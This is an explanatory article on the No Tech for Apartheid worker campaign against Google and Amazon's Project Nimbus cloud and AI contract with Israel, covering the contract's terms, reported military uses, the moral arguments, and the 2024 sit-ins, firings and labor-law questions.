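# No Tech for Apartheid: the worker campaign against Google and Amazon's Project Nimbus

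## What No Tech for Apartheid is and how it organized

No Tech for Apartheid (NOTA) is a campaign to make Google and Amazon drop Project Nimbus, the 2021 contract under which they supply cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI) services to the Israeli government. Employees of both companies run it with outside advocacy groups. It started in October 2021 and became widely known in April 2024, when Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices. The campaigners say Israeli agencies, including the military, can use the services to monitor, displace or attack Palestinians. Google says Nimbus serves civilian ministries such as health and education and is not aimed at weapons or intelligence. Amazon has said little about the contract.

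### The contract

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing and ready-made software, including AI tools, from a company's data centers, so a government doesn't have to run every server itself. Nimbus works much like a purchasing framework, in which the state negotiates terms once and public bodies then buy under them. IUCC, which arranges cloud services for academic research in Israel, offers discounted Google and Amazon services this way. Procurement officials in the Finance Ministry began the project in early 2019.

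On April 21, 2021, the ministry announced that Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had beaten Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (Orbach, 2021) reports that Oracle and Microsoft had both gone to court the week before to delay the announcement. Almost everyone gives the deal's value as $1.2 billion, but the article describes that sum as the initial investment in data centers in Israel, meant to keep government information inside the country. The government announced the signed contract on May 24, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021). The contract runs for seven years, and Israel may extend it to 23 years.

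*Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services*, by Google vice president Daniels (2021), lists the customers as ministries, authorities, state-owned companies, universities, health organizations and municipalities. Amazon's announcement had a similar list. Neither company mentioned the military, but the Finance Ministry had named "the defense system" among the users. Much of the later dispute stems from that difference.

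The signing also came in the same month as 11 days of fighting in Gaza, and many Palestinian employees saw the two events as inseparable. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* (Perrigo, 2024), a TIME report that drew on interviews with ten current and former Google workers, describes the more general objections. The workers pointed to the ministry's statement about defense users, the surveillance potential of Google's AI tools, and Google's apparent inability to see what a government customer does with them. These objections concern possible uses, and Perrigo reported no evidence that either company's technology had played a part in killing civilians. In The Media Line's *Google's Project Nimbus a 'Game-Changer' for Israel*, Israeli technology executives said that the project had nothing to do with surveillance.

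### From two letters to a coalition

The organizing began in May 2021 as two separate efforts. Organizers told Field, in *Google, Amazon face new protests over contract with Israeli government and military*, that 10 to 15 Amazon workers wrote to their executives at about the same time as a group of that size at Google asked its leadership to support Palestinian staff. Neither letter got an official reply. The two groups then found each other and set up a joint committee in June, according to the organizers' history in Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community*. They had met mostly through company chat and posting platforms, where they took a colleague's sharing of a petition or an article as a sign that the person was worth approaching.

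Google's management in Israel gave employees little reason to keep the matter internal. In July 2021 Boaz Maoz, the head of Google Cloud in Israel, told Orbach (2021, *Only the State of Israel will decide*) that the company listened to its employees but that their opinions did not affect how it ran its business. He said Google would honor every word of the contract.

On October 12 the workers published an open letter in The Guardian. Common Dreams' *'A Huge Deal'* (2021) reported that nearly 100 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it by then. The signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. They objected to Nimbus and to their employers' work for the Pentagon, U.S. immigration authorities and police departments, and they asked both companies to stop contracting with "any and all militarized organizations."

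More than 40 organizations launched NOTA the next day. Their launch statement, Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers*, already reported more than 500 signers. The most prominent founders were Jewish Voice for Peace, a Jewish group critical of Israel, and MPower Change, a Muslim-led advocacy group.

Employees and outside groups play different roles in the campaign. Employees can reach colleagues and question managers, but they risk their careers, and many stay anonymous. The outside groups, which don't face that risk, collected almost 40,000 petition messages to executives, helped workers talk to the press, and brought in legal organizations such as Palestine Legal and the Center for Constitutional Rights, which wrote to both companies about the workers' right to organize.

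Critics take this as a sign that the campaign belongs to the outside groups. InfluenceWatch's *No Tech for Apartheid*, a hostile profile, classes NOTA as a project of Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, and Google has said that the protesters "largely don't work at Google." Workers at both companies had been organizing for five months before the coalition existed, which weakens the stronger version of this charge. But the outside groups did launch the public campaign, and they bring many of the people who attend its protests.

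### Demands, name and neighbors

The campaign's central demand has always been that Google and Amazon cancel Nimbus. It also makes a broader, vaguer demand that they end all ties with what it calls Israeli apartheid. By April 2024, the organizers at Google were also asking the company to stop what they described as harassment and censorship of Muslim employees, and to address a health and safety crisis among staff targeted for their views.

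NOTA modeled its name on "No Tech for ICE," the Latino advocacy group Mijente's campaign against companies that supply U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That campaign began when organizers noticed ICE picking people up in "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with the agency. *The Fight Against Big Tech's Impact on Deportations* (Batista, 2025) recounts how Mijente traced the information ICE was using to technology companies and data brokers. NOTA also adopted Mijente's approach of putting pressure on suppliers, which have customers, recruits and a public image to protect and so may respond to protest even when a government agency does not. In July 2022 the two campaigns joined other groups in disrupting the keynote speech at an AWS conference in New York. Motherboard reported that some of the audience booed the protesters and clapped as security carried them out.

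"Apartheid" was South Africa's system of racial rule, and international law now treats the practice as a crime wherever it occurs. No Tech For Apartheid's website bases its use of the word for Israel on the conclusions of Human Rights Watch and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem that Israel maintains an apartheid regime over Palestinians. Amnesty International has reached a similar conclusion. The Israeli government rejects the word, has called such reports false and biased, and defends its restrictions on Palestinians as protection against attacks. One protester told World Socialist Web Site (2024) that the name reflected organizers' expectation that Israel would use the AI to surveil Palestinians. Since the start of the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, campaigners have also accused Israel of genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies.

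Some NOTA members belong to the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, but NOTA itself is not a union. The Alphabet Workers Union had more than 1,100 members when it endorsed the campaign in 2022. Cheyne, a Google engineer who belongs to both groups, told Dinamopress' *No Tech For Apartheid* in March 2024 that a single-issue campaign has a focus and flexibility that a union cannot always offer. Cheyne also argued that having a say in how one's work is used is a matter of working conditions. That claim became important once Google began firing people, because U.S. labor law protects joint action over working conditions far more clearly than political protest.

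Most No Tech for Apartheid organizers have had no inside knowledge of Nimbus to disclose, so the campaign is not mainly a whistleblower group. Organizers have complained about the lack of information. Lau Barrios of MPower Change said in 2022 that Google and Amazon workers who had spoken to the campaign had no idea what the project was. The training documents that revived the protests that summer reached the public through The Intercept, a news site.

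NOTA overlaps more with the boycott movement. Common Dreams (2021) listed the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) Movement, which calls for economic pressure on Israel as a whole, among NOTA's founding groups. NOTA targets only one contract and its two suppliers, so a Google engineer can support it without boycotting anything else. However, its demand to end all ties is close to the BDS position, and opponents tend to treat the two as the same.

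### Petitions, protests and two disputed departures

Organizers inside Google routinely recruited colleagues through information sessions, lunches, one-on-one conversations, and petitions passed around internal mailing lists. They also used Memegen, an internal site for jokes and complaints, because management finds it hard to shut down a post there once it has spread. Google controls all of these channels to some degree, so organizers sometimes met on the sidewalk outside. Cheyne thought the main obstacle was a culture in which most technology workers avoid anything that feels political. Organizers also faced active opposition, and after one round of lunches someone posted photographs of the participants on Twitter with insults.

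The first dispute to attract wide attention concerned Ariel Koren, a Jewish marketing manager for Google's education products who had worked at the company for seven years. She had helped found Jewish Diaspora in Tech, a group of employees who opposed Nimbus and disagreed with Google's official Jewish staff group. In *No Tech for Apartheid* (2022), a Democracy Now! broadcast interview, Koren said she spoke publicly against the contract while on leave in November 2021. On her second day back, Google told her that her role was moving to São Paulo and that she had 17 business days to accept the move or lose the role. She called this retaliation.

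Google and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector workers' right to act together, each investigated and found no wrongdoing. Elder of Ziyon (2022), a pro-Israel blog, interprets the NLRB's dismissal letter as showing that Google decided on the move before Koren began her protest. If so, her public statements cannot have caused the decision, but employees had been organizing against Nimbus internally since May, so the order of events depends on which protest is counted. Koren's case rests largely on timing, which is suggestive but weak evidence of motive. Fortune (2022) reported that she did not have to move in the end. She still announced her resignation in August 2022.

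Fifteen other Google workers published their own accounts alongside hers, nearly all anonymously. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus are Sharing Stories and Organizing Action this Thursday* (2022), a Palestinian employee of almost ten years described human resources staff warning colleagues over pro-Palestinian remarks, and a Jewish employee accused members of the official Jewish group of reporting fellow Jews for antisemitism because they had defended Palestinians. The accounts give only one side, but they help explain why organizers turned to street protests, where a crowd could show hesitant colleagues that others agreed with them.

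On September 8, 2022, hundreds of technology workers demonstrated in New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Durham, North Carolina. Google Cloud spokesperson Atle Erlingsson told Field that the protesters were misrepresenting the contract. The protests did not change either company's position.

The war in Gaza brought the campaign new members and larger crowds. KQED (2023) reported that an estimated 500 people gathered outside Google's San Francisco offices on December 14, 2023, and that a dozen of them lay on the sidewalk under white sheets printed with the company's logo. Google replied that Nimbus was not a military program. One protester, Khaled Allen, a software engineer of part-Palestinian descent, said he had come because he believed Google was generally a force for good.

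On March 4, 2024, Eddie Hatfield, a 23-year-old Google Cloud engineer, interrupted a speech by Barak Regev, Google's managing director for Israel, at a conference in Manhattan. Hatfield stood up and shouted that he refused to build technology that "powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance." The audience booed, and Regev said that making room for different opinions was a privilege of working at a company with democratic values. Google fired Hatfield three days later.

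Google says Hatfield interfered with a colleague's presentation at an official company-sponsored event, which broke its policies "regardless of the issue," and denies that the firing was retaliation. Hatfield told Perrigo that he had first raised his concerns with Google's leaders, without success, and that Google wanted to make an example of him. Nobody disputes what he did, only Google's motive for firing him. Vidana Abdel Khalek, who worked on trust and safety policy at Google, resigned on March 25 and said the firing had confirmed her decision.

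Organizers also sought support from the companies' potential future employees. By mid-2022 they were in touch with students who had refused internships at Google and Amazon, and in June 2024 this effort grew into a public pledge. More than 1,100 people from more than 120 universities, who described themselves as science and engineering students or young workers, promised not to take jobs or internships at either company until it left Nimbus. The pledge was meant to make recruiting harder for the companies while they kept the contract. Its effect is hard to judge without knowing how many of the signers either company would have hired. Hasan Ibraheem, whom Google fired after the April 2024 sit-in in New York, has continued the student organizing by building a network that connects students with former technology workers, according to The Nation (2026).

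### Amazon's part, and the size of the campaign

Amazon was the bigger winner of the tender. Its *AWS to Open Data Centers in Israel* (2021) calls the company the government's "primary cloud provider." On the day the open letter appeared, about three quarters of the signatures came from Amazon employees. But by September 2022, organizers counted more than 1,080 signers at Google and about 480 at Amazon, and from then on the campaign centered on Google.

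Part of the reason is probably that Google workers had already forced their company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon drone program, in 2018, and Google had published AI principles that they could hold it to. Amazon's workers had a smaller precedent. Bathool Syed, a content strategist there, told Field that they were encouraged by Amazon's one-year moratorium on selling facial recognition to the police, which followed protests by workers and others.

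Some Amazon employees joined the Seattle demonstration covered in GeekWire's *I don't want to work for a military contractor*, and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff environmental group, had endorsed NOTA by early 2024. But outside groups led much of the visible protest against Amazon, including the 2022 conference disruption and another in July 2023. JNS's *Anti-Israel protesters disrupt keynote speech at Amazon summit* reports that five people interrupted the 2023 keynote. Google disputed the campaign's description of Nimbus in detail, while Amazon said only that it offers its technology to all customers, wherever they are, and respects its employees' right to express themselves.

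In April 2024 members told Perrigo that around 40 Google employees were closely involved in organizing and that hundreds more sympathized. InfluenceWatch, citing the same article after an update two days later, puts membership at more than 200. Both numbers could be right if the first counts core organizers and the second counts everyone who had joined. Either is a tiny share of Alphabet's workforce of about 180,000 at the time. The latest description, *No Tech for Apartheid Memory* by former Google engineer and NOTA organizer Montes (2026), reports a presence in Google and Amazon offices across the United States and abroad but gives no head count.

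## What the Nimbus contract permits, and the argument for refusing the work

The campaign's case for refusing the work rests on four claims: that Israeli military and security bodies can use Nimbus, that Google and Amazon cannot stop uses their own rules would forbid, that such uses contribute to grave harm to Palestinians, and that people who build a general-purpose platform share responsibility for what customers do with it. Government documents and leaks support the claims about access and control well. There is much less public evidence for the claim about harm, at least evidence connecting Nimbus itself to a particular act. The claim about responsibility is a moral judgment, so leaks cannot settle it.

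### Who can use Nimbus

When asked about the military, Google usually says that its work under Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" connected with weapons or spying. A workload is anything a customer runs on the cloud, from a payroll system to an image-recognition program. Google's statement is about the project's purpose. It doesn't rule out the army as a customer, and its wording leaves room for military work that Google considers routine. The Israeli government's own description of the project, quoted by KQED, lists the Defense Ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the partners leading it.

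The first details came from training material on an online portal for Nimbus users, which The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) described. Google was offering government staff its full set of cloud AI tools, including tools to detect faces, sort images, track objects and guess at emotions. The material also mentioned courses for particular agencies, such as the Defense Ministry. Most of it was standard teaching material that Google uses with customers elsewhere, so it is evidence that Israeli agencies could use these tools, but not that they did.

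TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry*, published in April 2024, offered evidence closer to actual military use. The ministry already had a "landing zone," a secure entry point to Google's cloud, and wanted help opening it to more military units. Under a draft contract dated March 27, 2024, Google would charge more than $1 million for consulting, after a 15% Nimbus discount. The copy was unsigned, but a Google employee had commented that the signatures would follow offline because this was "an Israel/Nimbus deal." Google had just described Nimbus to TIME as work for civilian ministries, and it declined to comment on the draft.

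The Nimbus contract also covers arms makers. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) cites a 63-page tender document that lists the bodies bound by the deal, including Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, state-owned manufacturers of drones and missiles. If they need cloud services, they must buy them from Google or Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it had begun moving some unclassified work to Amazon.

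In February 2024 Gaby Portnoy, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, credited the Nimbus cloud with helping Israeli forces in battle, without giving details. Internal Google documents that The Washington Post obtained in January 2025 describe employees hurrying to widen the Defense Ministry's access to AI tools after October 7, 2023. One of the tools was Vertex, a platform for running AI on a customer's own data, according to Ynet's *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarizing the Post's findings, notes that the military was still asking for new AI technology in November 2024. The IDF, Google and Amazon declined to comment.

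According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), two confidential Google reports show that the company expected unclassified work from both the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. A second contract, code-named Natrolite, was to cover classified work. Nimbus itself was not meant for secret data, which partly supports Google's public statement. But Google also planned a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company and join drills with security agencies. Google did not answer questions about Natrolite.

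A whistleblower complaint has since raised the question of whether Google staff helped directly with military work. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) reported in February that a former Google employee had filed the complaint with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, according to documents in the complaint, someone with an IDF email address asked Google's cloud support for help getting Gemini, the company's main AI model, to identify drones, armored vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The name matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the whistleblower says is an IDF contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran tests, and the user later reported that the problem had gone away on its own.

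The former employee argues that this broke Google's AI Principles, which at the time ruled out AI for weapons, and that Google therefore misled its investors. Google replied that it had given ordinary help-desk advice to an account spending less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The Post noted that object tracking in Google's separate video-analysis service is free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would cover roughly 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes. Gemini's prices differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small bill could cover a serious trial, though hardly continuous wartime surveillance. Filing a complaint does not mean that the SEC will investigate, and the Post's account does not establish that the customer bought the service through Nimbus.

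### What the companies can refuse

Google says that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave employees the same assurance at a question-and-answer session in October 2024. The rules forbid customers from violating other people's legal rights or using the services in ways that can cause death or serious injury.

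The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an official overview under which a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" are "the only terms that shall apply." Israel's Finance Ministry keeps those terms confidential. A separate document covers the Nimbus marketplace, where agencies get software from other companies, and rules out restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules. In December 2020, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that winning the bid would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government," which Israel could change unilaterally.

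The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published the fullest account of the terms in October 2025. Their joint investigation drew on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations. Yuval Abraham's article for +972, which The Wire republished, describes two unusual demands.

The first provision prevents the suppliers from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A supplier that cut off a customer would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israeli officials wanted this protection because they expected pressure from employees,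 shareholders and foreign courts. Microsoft, which lost the Nimbus tender and works under separate contracts, was free to withdraw some services from the Israeli military in September 2025.

The second demand concerns secret court orders. U.S. law lets the authorities compel American cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad, and a court can forbid the company to tell the customer. If that happened to Google with Israeli data, it would have to pay the Israeli government a four-digit sum in shekels within 24 hours of handing over the data. The sum would be the requesting country's telephone dialing code followed by zeros. The U.S. code is +1, so Google would pay 1,000 shekels. For Italy, whose code is +39, it would pay 3,900. If Google concluded that the order ruled out even this hint, it would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000. Israel would then know that some foreign authority had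 its data, but not which one.

Former U.S. prosecutors told The Guardian that such a signal could violate an American gag order. Israeli officials had also written that their demands "might collide" with U.S. law.

Both companies deny wrongdoing. Google called it "absurd" to suggest that it had taken part in illegal activity, and said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong." Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025) reports similar denials from both companies. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless." Neither company said whether it had ever sent a coded payment, and Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The denials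 therefore mostly concern the companies' conduct and do not refute the reported wording of the contract.

Google's assurances and the leaked terms could both be accurate in a narrow sense. Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy, as The Intercept reported in 2025. But Google's staff had judged the risk of a breach "relatively low," because they read the policy as banning harmful content such as computer viruses, which a government was unlikely to post. They also expected Israel's requirements to prevail if they conflicted with Google's terms. So the policy may well apply to Nimbus, but Google has little power to enforce it against the uses that worry its employees.

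Enforcement would also require knowing what the customer is doing. Before bidding, Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into Israel's use of its software. Amazon says it cannot see into its customers' workloads. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to assess the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military.

AutoML makes oversight harder still. It lets customers train models on their own data for almost any purpose, then download them and run them offline, where Google can't see how they are used. Google limited Cloud Vision, its ready-made image service, to detecting that a picture contains a face, without identifying whose it is.

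Leaving the deal is also difficult. In 2021 a Finance Ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender did not allow the suppliers to end service to the government. Google's staff noted that if Israel used its option to extend the contract, there would be "limited ability for Google to walk away." These terms make cancellation expensive, but they also strengthen the campaign's case for cancellation over reform, since a stricter usage policy would change little if Google could not enforce it.

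Neither company appears to have renegotiated the contract since the leak. In April 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in *Google and Amazon* that the companies had ignored known risks, and it criticized Google for refusing to clear up contradictions about the contract's terms. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported a new agreement between Google and the Pentagon that same month. That deal is separate from Nimbus, but it suggests that Google no longer avoids classified military work.

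### From access to harm

Proof that the military could use Nimbus does not establish that Nimbus helped to kill anyone. The most informative reporting on this point is an August 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call, which Responsible Statecraft republished as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*. It quotes a conference talk by Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit. Dembinsky said the army's internal cloud, which soldiers used to mark targets and watch drone footage, became overloaded after the ground invasion of Gaza in October 2023. The army then turned to commercial providers, whose storage and AI, she said, gave it "very significant operational effectiveness." Her slides carried the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

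Dembinsky did not say which services the army had bought or what they did. The army told the reporters that its classified information and attack systems had stayed on internal servers. Security sources said that most of the army's wartime purchases from Google and Amazon went through Nimbus. These statements are good evidence that commercial clouds, probably including Nimbus, helped the army fight, but they do not connect any particular service to an airstrike.

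The same investigation does make that connection for Amazon. Three security sources said Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate kept one of its mass surveillance systems for Gaza on Amazon's cloud. According to three sources who took part in attacks, the system supplied "supplementary information" before some airstrikes on suspected militants, and some of those strikes killed many civilians. Defense sources, however, called the Amazon material "negligible" compared with what the army held internally. An intelligence officer described using it to find out who was in a building full of refugees where a senior Hamas member was hiding, and the army called off the attack. The reporters could not confirm that the army had bought this storage under Nimbus.

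Nothing comparable is public about Google. TIME found no evidence that the military used Google's cloud for targeting. The task in the 2024 drone-footage request had obvious military uses, but the former employee who linked it to operations in Gaza cited no specific evidence. OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024), an entry in a public monitor of AI harms, classes the contract as a "hazard," meaning a plausible risk, because the news article behind the entry documented no direct harm. That article predates the 2025 leaks, but they revealed more about the contract's terms than about any particular attack.

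The campaign can fairly reply that the contract helps keep such evidence hidden. EFF goes further and calls waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness." This has some force, but a lack of evidence cannot by itself count against the companies, or any company with a confidential contract would be suspect. A more careful argument relies on risk. Google's staff wrote before the bid that its services could facilitate human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank," and the company then accepted terms that left it unable to check whether they did.

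The West Bank also provides a simpler argument that the contract causes harm. The tender lists the Settlement Division, a quasi-governmental body that helps expand Israeli settlements there, as an obligatory customer. The campaign objects to the division's ordinary work, so this argument doesn't depend on uncovering a secret military use. The International Court of Justice has advised that Israel's occupation is unlawful, which Israel disputes. The division must use Nimbus for any cloud services it buys, but what it has bought, if anything, is not public.

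There is a separate dispute about how grave the harm is and what to call it. The Gaza Health Ministry, which does not distinguish civilians from combatants, had counted more than 71,000 Palestinians killed by early 2026. A UN commission of inquiry and several human rights organizations have called Israel's conduct genocide. Israel denies this and says it is fighting Hamas, whose attack of October 7 killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians. The campaign's argument does not depend on calling the war genocide. Someone who rejects that term may still think the war has killed too many people to justify assisting it, though people who consider the war justified will probably see little wrong with the contract.

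### Whether the builders share responsibility

Much of what Nimbus provides is ordinary. In October 2023, Google Cloud was offering Israeli ministries backup, disaster recovery and security monitoring under the contract, services that any tax office or hospital needs (Google Cloud, 2023). One view is that an engineer who maintains a system for customers around the world is no more responsible for an airstrike than someone who works for the electric company.

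Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, rejects the comparison. She told The Intercept in 2024 that armies can only fight through the data systems they depend on, so supplying those systems to weapons makers implicates Google "however indirectly." A Google worker who reviewed the 2022 training documents said that image analysis can search surveillance footage for particular people in a way that no human staff could, which makes it far more useful to an army than electricity or storage alone.

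Both sides have a point, because the work varies so much. Fixing a database that thousands of companies use is only weakly connected to anything the IDF does, while designing the Defense Ministry's own entry point to the cloud, or helping a military user find soldiers in aerial video, is connected much more closely. But many employees cannot tell which kind of work they are doing.

Another objection is that an elected government has a right to buy computing and to defend its citizens. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described the company as a partner to "like-minded governments" that share democratic values. Anatoly Kushnir, co-founder of a firm that helps Israeli military units move to the cloud, told +972 that the same companies run similar systems for the United States, Britain and NATO. Rafael makes the missiles that the campaign objects to, but it also sells Iron Dome, which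 shoots down rockets fired at Israel. Refusing the whole contract would also mean refusing the defensive work and the health ministry.

Critics answer that Israel's right to buy these services does not oblige the companies to sell them. Both companies say they follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard under which companies should look for abuses linked to their products and try to prevent them. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that accepting a contract without the means to do this "flies against the whole idea of due diligence." This criticism supports withholding some tools or demanding oversight at least as well as it supports cancellation. It favors cancellation mainly because Israel reportedly would not accept such limits.

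There is almost no legal precedent for holding a software supplier complicit in a military's crimes. A court would probably ask whether Google knew, or should have known, that its software was enabling atrocities. Lawyers discuss possible liability for the company or its executives, so engineers who speak of complicity are mostly making a moral claim about their own part in the work.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that Israel could replace any one supplier, in which case a refusal would protect nobody. According to the documents the Post obtained, a Google employee warned in the weeks after October 7 that the Defense Ministry might turn to Amazon if Google did not meet its requests. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move surveillance data from Microsoft to Amazon after Microsoft restricted its access.

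The campaign's partial answer is to target both Nimbus suppliers at once. Replacing both would be slow and costly because they have built data centers in Israel for the project. Avi Dadon, who formerly ran purchasing for the Defense Ministry, told +972 that returning from the cloud to the army's own servers is "almost impossible." This suggests that a joint withdrawal would matter, but also that Israel would fight it hard. Many workers have a different reason for refusing, which does not depend on the effect. Someone who thinks an act is wrong can decline to take part even if a colleague will do it instead. Eddie Hatfield, the engineer who interrupted a Google executive in March 2024, spoke of what he refused to build, and Perrigo does not quote him predicting that Israel would go without it.

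The final question is who gets to decide. Google's managers had weighed the risks before they bid. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the deal personally, and the company estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, partly from banks and private firms. Executives answer to shareholders for such choices, and employees who disagree can leave, as at least two did over Nimbus in early 2024. A company would be hard to run if any group of staff could veto a customer, and the next group might have very different politics.

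The workers reply that Google made promises about its technology when it recruited them. Emaan Haseem, a cloud engineer whom Google fired after the April 2024 sit-ins, had avoided weapons manufacturers when looking for a job, and asked why Google should pretend to be "any better than Raytheon," the American arms maker. Ariel Koren argued in 2022 that Google owed its employees an explanation of how the contract fitted its ethical commitments. This argument gives employees a good claim to be told what they are building and to decline to build it, but a weaker claim to decide for the whole company by demanding that it cancel Nimbus.

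## The April 2024 sit-ins, the firings and U.S. labor law

On April 16, 2024, less than six weeks after Google fired Eddie Hatfield, employees held NOTA sit-ins inside the company's buildings in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Supporters rallied outside Google offices, including one in Seattle. More than 100 protesters turned out, according to the NPR report *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'* (Kerr, 2024).

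### Two offices, nine arrests

The New York protest began around noon. Employees hung a 15-foot banner reading "No tech for genocide" down an open staircase, gave speeches and handed out leaflets. NOTA organizer Zelda Montes, then a software engineer at YouTube, told Kerr that they also played the card game Uno. Security guards told them to leave or face arrest, but the police took about eight hours to arrive, and by then most of the staff had gone home. Officers handcuffed the four people who still refused to go, including Montes, and kept them in jail for about three and a half hours.

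The best account of the Sunnyvale sit-in comes from Judge Beth Labson Freeman's September 2025 ruling, summarized by Legal Newsline, in a lawsuit brought by fired workers. Judges generally assume at this early stage of a case that the plaintiffs' version of events is true, so her account is not a finding of fact. More than a dozen employees went up to the sixth floor, where Google Cloud chief Thomas Kurian has his office. The area was unlocked, and Kurian's office was open and empty. A few taped a banner inside the window that read "Thomas Kurian, Drop Project Nimbus." Other signs read "end worker retaliation" and "no AI for military."

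Security told the group that Google had revoked their access and asked them to move to a common area on the fourth floor. About ten people left right away. The other five stayed and read a list of demands over a livestream. At around 3:30 p.m. security told the five that they were on administrative leave and had to leave the building by 5:30. At 7 p.m. they again refused to leave, and police arrested them. Including the four in New York, police made nine arrests, all for trespassing.

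According to a separate lawsuit described in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026), the protesters demanded that Google cancel Nimbus, address the harassment and censorship of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, and address a mental health crisis among staff that they said Nimbus had caused. Much of the later legal argument depends on the last two demands, which concern how Google treats its workers.

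### The firings and the dispute over bystanders

Google fired 28 people the next evening. Quartz published the memo that Chris Rackow, the company's head of security, sent to all employees. Rackow wrote that the protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property," physically blocked colleagues from working and made them feel threatened. He said this broke several policies, including the code of conduct and the policy on harassment, and that anyone who expected Google to overlook such behavior in the future should "think again."

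That same week, chief executive Sundar Pichai published a note to staff titled *Building for our AI future*. Most of it is about merging research and hardware teams, and it never mentions Nimbus or the firings. But near the end Pichai told employees that "this is a business," and not a place to disrupt coworkers or "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics." Rackow had objected only to the protesters' conduct, a reason Google could defend whatever the protest was about. Pichai's remark also covers political debate itself, so the fired workers could cite it as a sign that Google also objected to their message.

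Early the following week Google fired more people, saying they had taken longer to identify because they had worn masks and left off their staff badges. Los Angeles Times' *Google fired at least 20 additional workers after last week's Gaza protest* (2024) reports that the company confirmed the new firings but would not give a number. The usual total of about 50 therefore comes from NOTA, which counted more than 20 people in the second round and, according to KSAT's *Google fires more workers who protested its deal with Israel* (2024), 30 instead of 28 in the first.

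The campaign and Google disagree about whether everyone Google fired took part in the sit-ins. No Tech for Apartheid's statement on the first firings said that Google had dismissed workers who "did not directly participate" and had found them through "a dragnet of in-office surveillance." A campaign spokeswoman, Jane Chung, said the second round included "non-participating bystanders." Google replied that everyone it fired had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings," and that it had checked this more than once. It told Berger (*'These mass, illegal firings will not stop us'*, 2024) that claims to the contrary were "just nonsense" and that it had livestream video and complaints from coworkers to prove it.

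Neither side has published evidence about individual cases. They may disagree partly about what counts as involvement. Nine people stayed until the police took them away, so Google must have fired around 40 who did not. Some of them may have sat in for hours and then left when security asked. Others may have helped with the planning, or stopped by to talk to friends. Google could call all of these people involved, while the campaign could say that some of them had not taken part directly.

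### Protected concerted activity

Most American employers can fire people for almost any reason the law does not specifically prohibit. One exception is Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection." Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. One example in the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* is a building firm that dismissed five workers, some of whom had described dangerous conditions in a YouTube video. The case settled, and the workers received full back pay.

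The main authority on "mutual aid or protection" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Eastex, a Texas paper company, had refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter on its property. One part urged workers to oppose amending the Texas constitution to include the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that make union membership compulsory. Another criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company argued that such political material had nothing to do with its relations with its employees.

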